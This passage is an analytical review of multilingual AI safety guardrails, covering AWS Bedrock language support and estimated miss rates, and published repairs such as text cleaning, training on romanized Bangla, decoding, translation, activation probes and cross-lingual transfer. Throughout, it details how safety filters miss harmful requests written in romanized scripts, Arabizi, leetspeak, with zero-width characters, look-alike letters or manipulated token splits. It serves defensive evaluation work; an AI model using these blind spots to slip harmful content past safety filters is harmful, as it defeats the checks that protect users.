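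| Language or written form | Word filter | Content filters and prompt attacks | Denied topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | supported | tuned and tested | tuned and tested |
| Chinese (Simplified), Japanese | – | tuned and tested | tuned and tested |
| Hindi in Devanagari | – | tuned and tested | tuned and tested |
| Thai, Burmese, Khmer | – | tested | tested |
| Lao | – | – | tested |
| Pinyin, romanized Japanese, romanized Hindi | – | – | tested |
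| Romanized Bengali, Arabic, Urdu or Thai | – | – | – |
| Tibetan | – | – | – |

The word filter covers only English, French and Spanish, which all use Latin letters and put spaces between words. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, it blocks exact matches, and one suggested use is blocking competitors' names. The filter has no stated support for Thai script, so a Thai company that wants to block a rival's name in that script cannot rely on it. The company could describe the rival as a denied topic, but a model would then have to judge each message and might make mistakes that a simple text search would not.

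AWS has tuned its classifiers for 17 languages, including Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words. It has tested but not tuned them for Indonesian and Turkish, which do, so spacing doesn't seem to determine which languages AWS tunes for. Most of the 17 have plenty of text and many customers, which fits the view that data, or the money to collect it, matters more to a classifier than word boundaries do.

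Romanized text has weaker coverage. AWS lists Latin-script Russian, Bulgarian and Serbian under its content filters, but lists Latin-script Hindi and Greek only under denied topics. A harmful request typed in romanized Hindi is therefore checked by a content filter that AWS has tuned for Hindi only in Devanagari. The list has no entry for code-mixed text. AWS warns that its guardrails "are ineffective with languages that aren't supported". AWS doesn't say whether "Arabic" includes Arabizi, but since it lists other romanized forms separately, customers shouldn't assume that it does.

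The languages Bedrock Guardrails supports depend on the tier a customer chooses. In the Classic tier, content filters and denied topics support only English, French and Spanish. A company using that tier for a Thai chatbot therefore has no stated protection in Thai, even though Thai is on the Standard tier's list.

### From a list to a miss rate

AWS launched the Standard tier in June 2025 with *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025), promising support for up to 60 languages and better handling of changes such as typing errors. Its later guide lists 84 entries for content filters, including some second scripts for the same language. Neither number measures how well the filters work, because "supported" means only that AWS has tested a language, and its definition sets no minimum score.

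AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) does give a measurement. In the company's own tests, the Standard tier reached a recall of over 78% and a balanced accuracy of over 88% for "the most common 14 languages". Since balanced accuracy averages recall and the share of harmless texts that a filter lets through, figures close to the stated minimums would mean

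share of harmless texts let through = 2 × 0.88 − 0.78 = 0.98

The filter would thus miss about 22% of harmful texts and wrongly flag about 2% of harmless ones.

These figures cover at most 14 of the 84 entries. Thai, Burmese and Khmer are probably not among the 14, because AWS has not tuned its filters for them. The average can also hide one very weak language, since it would still be 78% if recall were 30% in one of the 14 and about 82% in each of the others.

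OpenAI's moderation service missed every harmful Burmese prompt in the test by Tasawong and colleagues. It is a different product from Amazon's, so that result can't fill the gaps in Amazon's figures. But a customer in Myanmar would want to see results for Burmese before relying on any such filter.

AWS strongly recommends that customers test the languages they intend to use. A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a filter misses harmful messages. If a filter misses 22 of 100 harmful Thai messages, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 31%. With 220 misses out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 20% to 25%. Customers would need a separate sample for each written form that their users type, since a filter that does well on Thai script may do poorly on romanized Thai. They would also need a sample of harmless messages to measure false alarms.

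## Trials of repairs

A developer whose filter misses too much in one written form can clean the text, train the filter on that form, convert each message into a more familiar form, or use a filter that learned from other languages. Training on the missing form has the clearest result so far, more than doubling a Bangla classifier's score on romanized prompts. Cleaning reverses some disguises almost perfectly in English, but one recent version would turn the Thai word for "water" into "rice field". No published trial seems to show that changing only the tokens reduces the harm a filter misses.

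### Cleaning the input

The best measurements of normalization come from a different task, detecting whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Many of these detectors use statistical traces, such as how predictable each word is, while safety filters are meant to detect harmful meaning. Odd characters may disrupt the two by different amounts, so the gains below may not be the same size for safety filters. Both trials also used only English.

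Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, ran nine detectors on texts by people and by language models. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged about 1% of unaltered human texts. When they inserted zero-width characters, a detector that averages how predictable the words are flagged 98% of the human texts as machine-written. Their cleaning program then did three things:

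1. It deleted the zero-width characters.
2. It replaced look-alike characters with the Latin letters they imitate, using a table of 47 pairs.
3. It applied NFKC normalization.

Cleaning restored 97% of the texts with zero-width characters to their exact original form, and the detector's false alarm rate fell back to 1%. On texts with look-alike letters, the detectors recovered between 86% and 104% of their usual detection rate. Cleaning did not help with synonyms, because they add no unusual characters to remove.

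Unlike most earlier trials, this one altered the human texts as well as the machine texts. The detector would have seemed to improve if only the machine texts had been altered, because its chance of ranking a machine text above a human one then rose from 75% to almost 100%. The chance was 58%, close to guessing, when both were altered. Results for safety filters can mislead in the same way. Llama Guard 3 caught more harmful prompts when they were romanized, but it also flagged many more safe ones. A trial of cleaning for a safety filter therefore needs harmless messages that contain the same odd characters as the harmful ones.

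A larger table of look-alikes did more harm than good. Unicode's full list, which has 1,861 entries that map to a basic Latin character, changed 15% of the unaltered texts, compared with 3% for the short table. It also raised false alarms on human texts in four of the nine detectors, while the short table raised them in none.

### Cleaning the training text

A developer can also clean the examples from which a filter learns. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, tested the two choices separately. They trained one detector on raw text and one on cleaned text, then gave each of them raw and cleaned input. The figures are the percentage of machine texts detected when the detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts:

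| Training text | Raw input | Cleaned input |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 93.8 | 96.6 |
| Cleaned | 79.5 | 94.5 |

Cleaning the input helped both detectors, almost entirely on texts with look-alike letters or zero-width spaces. On raw input, the detector trained on cleaned text caught only 11% of texts with look-alike letters and 1% of texts with zero-width spaces, while the detector trained on raw text caught 86% and 74%. When the input was cleaned, the detector trained on cleaned text caught 97% of both, the same as for unaltered text. On two other English collections, which contain no such characters, cleaning the input made almost no difference.

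Cleaning the training text removes useful examples, because it makes an altered text identical to its original and developers normally delete duplicates. In a sample of 1,892 texts, only 1,223 distinct ones remained after cleaning, so the detector never learned what altered text looks like.

This loss clearly matters when the developer cleans only the training text and leaves the input raw. It was 14 points in that case, so the practice is best avoided. Whether the loss matters is less certain when the developer also cleans the input. It was then 2 points for the detectors in the table and 7 for a version with extra linguistic features, but three training runs of a single configuration differed by as much as 10.7 points.

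### What cleaning does to Thai, Hindi and Persian

The cleaning program of Mady and colleagues also deletes combining marks and invisible format characters. In English this turns *é* into *e*, which rarely matters. In other languages it can produce a different word:

| Language | Original | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Thai | น้ำ, "water" | นา, "rice field" |
| Hindi | कुल (*kul*), "total" | कल (*kal*), "tomorrow" |
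| Persian | نامه‌ای, "a letter" | نامهای |
| Persian | نام‌های, "names of" | نامهای |

The Thai word loses its tone mark and the small circle that is part of its vowel. The Hindi word loses its vowel sign. The two Persian phrases differ only in the position of a zero-width non-joiner, so removing it makes them identical.

Even the gentler cleaning by Shill and Nandi deletes zero-width spaces, which may be the only marks between words in a Khmer text. Their table of look-alikes would also replace the Cyrillic *а* in ordinary Russian with a Latin *a*. Russian words would then mix two scripts, which some filters treat as a sign of disguise.

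The consequences depend on the filter. If a word list goes through the same cleaning as the messages, an entry for "water" still matches "water" but also matches "rice field". A guard model would receive misspelled Thai of a kind it has rarely seen, and might miss more harmful messages. Nobody seems to have measured either effect, and Mady and colleagues call the use of their method on non-Latin scripts an open question.

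A narrower rule could avoid most of this damage. A program could replace a Cyrillic letter only when the rest of the word is Latin, and delete invisible characters only between Latin letters. That would leave ordinary Thai, Hindi, Persian and Russian unchanged, but no one has published a trial of this rule either.

### Training on every written form

Cleaning can't turn romanized Bangla back into Bangla script, because the text has no out-of-place characters to fix. Kabir and colleagues instead trained a classifier, BanglaShield, on all three written forms in their benchmark. They started from MuRIL, a small language model for Indian languages whose general training included transliterated text. The classifier has 237 million parameters, less than 1% as many as Gemma 4 31B, the best of the six language models on romanized prompts.

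The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the benchmark's four labels. To find out how much each form contributes, Kabir and colleagues also trained a version on each form alone:

| Tested on | Trained on all three | Trained on Bangla script | Trained on code-mixed text | Trained on romanized text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.8 | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 |
| Code-mixed text | 88.3 | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 |
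| Romanized text | 84.4 | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 |

A classifier that learned only from Bangla script scored 39.4 on romanized prompts. The same model with the same tokenizer scored 80.2 after learning from romanized versions of the same prompts. The new examples therefore closed most of the gap to its score in Bangla script:

(80.2 − 39.4) / (87.2 − 39.4) = 85%

So most of this failure came from a lack of labelled examples in Latin letters, and a developer could repair that part without changing the tokenizer. The remaining 7 points may come from distinctions that romanized spelling loses, from worse tokenization, or from MuRIL's weaker knowledge of romanized text.

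The version trained on all three forms did at least as well on each form as the version that specialized in it. It also had three times as many training texts, although they all came from the same 7,172 prompts. A program produced the extra texts, so nobody had to label anything twice.

These scores are probably higher than the classifier would reach on real messages, because the training and test prompts come from the same six collections. Three of those collections contribute no safe prompts to the test, so a classifier can correctly label their prompts unsafe just by recognizing their style. The scores also come from a single training run.

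The safe prompts are a weak test of false alarms because all but 122 of them are the templated product complaints, which BanglaShield always labelled correctly. Kabir and colleagues do not report its false alarm rate, but its F1 scores imply that it flagged about 17 safe prompts in Bangla script and 24 in romanized form. These are only 2.4% and 3.4% of all the safe prompts, but about 14% and 20% of the 122 that are not complaints, and a filter that wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary messages would be hard to use.

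The other weak point is spelling, because a single program romanized both the training and the test prompts for BanglaShield, making the spelling much the same in both. A developer would need to test the repair on real messages to find out how well it works with everyday spelling. Nobody seems to have published a trial of the same repair on romanized Thai, Khmer or Burmese.

### Decoding before answering

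A repair that needs no training is to have the chatbot convert the message itself. Bin Safi tested this in two turns. The model first rewrites the request in its usual script, and then receives its own rewriting as a new request. The trial covered five models and three kinds of rewritten text, with 50 harmful requests for each of the 15 combinations. Averaged over the five models, the refusal rates were:

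| Written form | Refused directly | Refused after decoding | Refused in the usual script | Accuracy of the decoding (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi in ITRANS | 33% | 67% | 93% | 0.90 |
| English in leetspeak | 51% | 59% | 99% | 0.78 |
| Arabic in Arabizi | 22% | 24% | 93% | 0.65 |

Refusal rose in 11 of the 15 combinations, stayed the same in one and fell in three. The largest rise was for Gemma-3-4B on ITRANS, from 34% to 86%. Gains tended to be larger where the decoding was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.62.

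The count of 11 overstates how generally the repair works. The average refusal rate doubled for ITRANS, which has fixed rules, but rose by less than 3 points for Arabizi, which has no fixed rules. Each of the three Arabizi gains was three to five requests, which could easily be chance. Decoding therefore helped least with the everyday romanization that chatbot users are likely to type.

A poor decoding can also lower the refusal rate. Llama-3.2-3B refused 74% of the leetspeak requests when given them directly, but only 42% after decoding them inaccurately itself. A service could avoid this by checking both the original and the decoded text and refusing if either looked harmful. Bin Safi did not test this approach, which would probably add false alarms.

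The rise in refusals doesn't mean an equal drop in harmful answers, because most replies before the repair were off topic. When a model decoded an Arabizi request wrongly, it often answered a harmless phrase, and specific harmful content appeared in at most 2% of any model's replies. Decoding also requires a second run of the model for each message. The trial included no harmless requests, so the effect of decoding on false alarms is unknown.

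An extra safety check doesn't help much if it has the same weakness as the model's answer. Kabir and colleagues used their recorded results to calculate what would happen if each of their six language models labelled a Bangla prompt first and refused whenever it chose "harmful" or "severe". Average compliance with harmful romanized requests would fall only from 34.0% to 29.1%, because the models gave most of these requests a milder label. The check would also block 14% of the romanized prompts that are offensive but ask for no harmful help, and 26% of such prompts in Bangla script.

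### Translating before judging

X-Guard, a safety filter by Upadhayay and Behzadan, uses a separate program to translate the message into English. A model then judges the translation, so it never has to read Burmese or any other script.

This may be why X-Guard did almost as well in Burmese as in English in the comparison by Tasawong and colleagues, where most filters did much worse in Burmese. X-Guard's English score was below the average of the fourteen filters, so the small gap between its scores does not mean it was an especially good filter. It's also unclear how much of the small gap is due to translation without a test of the same judge on untranslated Burmese.

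Translation quality limits the judge's accuracy. A translation error can remove the harm from a request, so that no judge can detect it, or add harm that wasn't there and cause a false alarm. Romanized text may be harder still to translate, since the translator must first identify the language and the word each spelling stands for. The models in the decoding trial had trouble with this in Arabizi.

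### Judging from the chatbot's internal representations

Translating or decoding a message can introduce errors. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) avoids both steps and judges whether a message is harmful from the numbers that the chatbot computes while processing it. Earlier experiments found that probes can use such numbers to separate harmful from harmless requests even when the model fails to refuse.

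The first task is to choose a layer in which the language matters as little as possible. Verma and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B English sentences and their translations, and calculated a score for each layer:

score = average similarity of a sentence and its translation − average similarity of unrelated sentences

The score for natural languages was highest at layer 57 of 81. OmniGuard is a small classifier trained on that layer's activations, averaged over all the tokens in a message. Its training data were 2,800 English examples in 37 versions, 29 in natural languages and eight in ciphers such as shifted alphabets.

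The only separate result for an unspaced script is weak. OmniGuard correctly labelled 68.7% of Thai tweets, even though Thai was one of its training languages. About 61% of the tweets must be toxic, because another filter, which flagged almost nothing in any test, labelled about 39% of them correctly. A filter that flagged every tweet would therefore score about 61%. Lao was among the languages OmniGuard had not seen in training, but Verma and colleagues give no separate score for it.

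The headline results look much better. OmniGuard averaged 86.4% on six multilingual test sets, compared with 83.2% for PolyGuard. But the scores of the filter that flagged almost nothing show that nine of the study's thirteen text sets contain only harmful messages. A filter that flagged everything would score 100% on those. PolyGuard did better on all four of the sets that also include harmless text:

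| Test set | OmniGuard | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Thai tweets | 68.7% | 70.5% |
| Ukrainian messages | 73.1% | 76.1% |
| Toxicity Jigsaw, translated | 76.7% | 78.3% |
| Toxic Text, translated | 75.1% | 76.5% |

PolyGuard's Thai figure can be calculated from its published average. OmniGuard's advantage lies in catching more harm on test sets where false alarms can't occur. Much of that advantage also comes from ciphers, on which OmniGuard scored 73% and PolyGuard 21%. OmniGuard led by 86% to 79% on languages with little training text, while PolyGuard led by 94% to 88% on languages with plenty.

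OmniGuard is fast because it reuses numbers the chatbot has already computed. It took 0.04 seconds in a test where the fastest other guard took 4.85. However, it needs access to those internal numbers, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it. It also depends on how well the chatbot understands the language. Its accuracy tended to be higher in languages where the same model was better at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. It can help with harmful requests that the model understands but doesn't refuse, but not with requests the model can't understand.

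### Learning from better-resourced languages

Labelled examples in one language can also help train a filter for another. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) built a small classifier for 100 languages using labelled text in only 13. They started from XLM-R, a multilingual language model, and sorted the languages into eight groups by how similarly XLM-R represents the same sentences. They picked one or two languages per group that had plenty of text and translated an English collection of labelled messages into them.

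Thai was not among the 13. These are average F1 scores over six test sets for the smaller and the larger version of CREST:

| Language | In training | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | yes | 83.7 | 86.3 |
| Javanese | no | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| Thai | no | 77.7 | 84.7 |
| Afrikaans | no | 82.7 | 84.0 |
| Icelandic | no | 78.5 | 82.6 |

In the smaller version, Thai had the lowest score of the twelve languages compared. In the larger version, it ranked in the middle, ahead of Afrikaans and Icelandic, which use Latin letters and put spaces between words. Both versions use the same tokenizer, so the way it splits Thai can't by itself explain the smaller version's low Thai score.

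One of the six test sets, HarmBench, has only harmful prompts. Precision is then always 1, so the F1 score gives the miss rate:

miss rate = 1 − F1 / (2 − F1)

By this formula, the smaller version missed 45% of the Thai prompts and 32% of the English ones. The larger version missed 23% in both languages.

Two further experiments suggest that labelled examples need not come from a language with the same kind of writing as the target language. A classifier trained only on Hindi, which has spaces between words, averaged 85.1 on six East and Southeast Asian languages, while one trained only on Chinese averaged 85.8. Training on both raised the average to 87.4. Bansal and Mishra also compared a Hindi-trained classifier with classifiers trained directly on Assamese and Sindhi, two languages with little available text. Direct training was 0.7 points better for Assamese and 0.5 points worse for Sindhi.

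This is encouraging for languages without labelled text, but the training examples and the main tests were both machine translations, which may be plainer and more alike than the prompts people write. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test of culturally specific material that was not translated for the study, the smaller version scored 69.4 and the larger one 56.8. Khmer and Burmese are among the 100 languages, but neither has a published score.

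CREST did well on messages that mix languages, with an F1 of 93.2 for the smaller version and 92.5 for the larger, compared with 76.9 for Llama Guard 3. Bansal and Mishra did not test it on romanized text. CREST may raise too many false alarms, since both versions scored about 93 on MultiJail, which contains only harmful prompts, but only 67.0 and 69.8 on XSTest, which checks for overreaction to harmless prompts. The paper does not report the false alarm rates needed to check this.

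### Bytes, characters and new token splits

None of the repairs so far changes the filter's input units except by changing the text. A more direct approach is to give the filter bytes or characters instead of learned tokens. The byte-level model ByT5 performed well on altered text, but in a test unrelated to harm. Mady and colleagues found that three detectors with different tokenizers all broke up words containing look-alike letters. They conclude that subword tokens in general have this weakness. Their comparison included no byte-level detector, so it can't show that bytes would remove it.

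Byte input would also take up more of a filter's input window. Each Thai code point takes three bytes, so a 512-byte window holds only about 170 of them. A filter that reads bytes or characters would still have to learn *nakrian* and นักเรียน ("student") from separate examples.

Re-tokenizing means splitting the same text into different tokens. Turning tokens back into text and applying the standard split would undo the manipulated splits that Geh and colleagues used to weaken refusal. It would not change how an ordinary Thai or Nepali message is split, because such a message already has the standard split.

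A filter could instead judge several different splits of each message and raise an alarm if any of them looks harmful. This might catch more harm, but the false alarms would add up. If each of five splits wrongly flagged 2% of harmless messages independently, together they would flag

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

A developer could also use a segmenter to put spaces between Thai words before the guard reads them. No published trial seems to have measured misses and false alarms in detecting harmful text for any of these ideas, or for the pre-tokenizer that keeps vowel marks inside words. That pre-tokenizer has so far been shown to help only with predicting text.

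### The repairs compared

| Repair | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence | False-alarm cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the input | invisible characters and look-alike letters | strong for detecting AI-written English, none for harmful text | none with a short table of look-alikes, higher in 4 of 9 detectors with the full list; unknown outside English |
| Training on every written form (BanglaShield) | no labelled examples in one form | a large gain in a controlled comparison, but one language and familiar sources | about 14% to 20% on safe prompts other than complaints |
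| Decoding first | the model can read a request but doesn't act on it | moderate for ITRANS, weak for Arabizi | not measured |
| Translating first (X-Guard) | a judge that is weak in the language | one comparison, without the same judge on untranslated text | unclear; mistranslations could add some |
| Classifier on internal representations (OmniGuard) | the model represents harm but doesn't act on it | mixed; behind PolyGuard wherever the test includes harmless text | not reported separately |
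| Transfer between languages (CREST) | few labelled examples in a language | moderate, mostly from machine-translated tests | not reported; the XSTest scores suggest a problem |
| Byte- or character-level classifier | splits that change with small changes in spelling | no results on harmful text | unknown |
| Re-tokenizing the input | unusual or unhelpful splits | no results on harmful text | unknown; combining several splits would probably add some |
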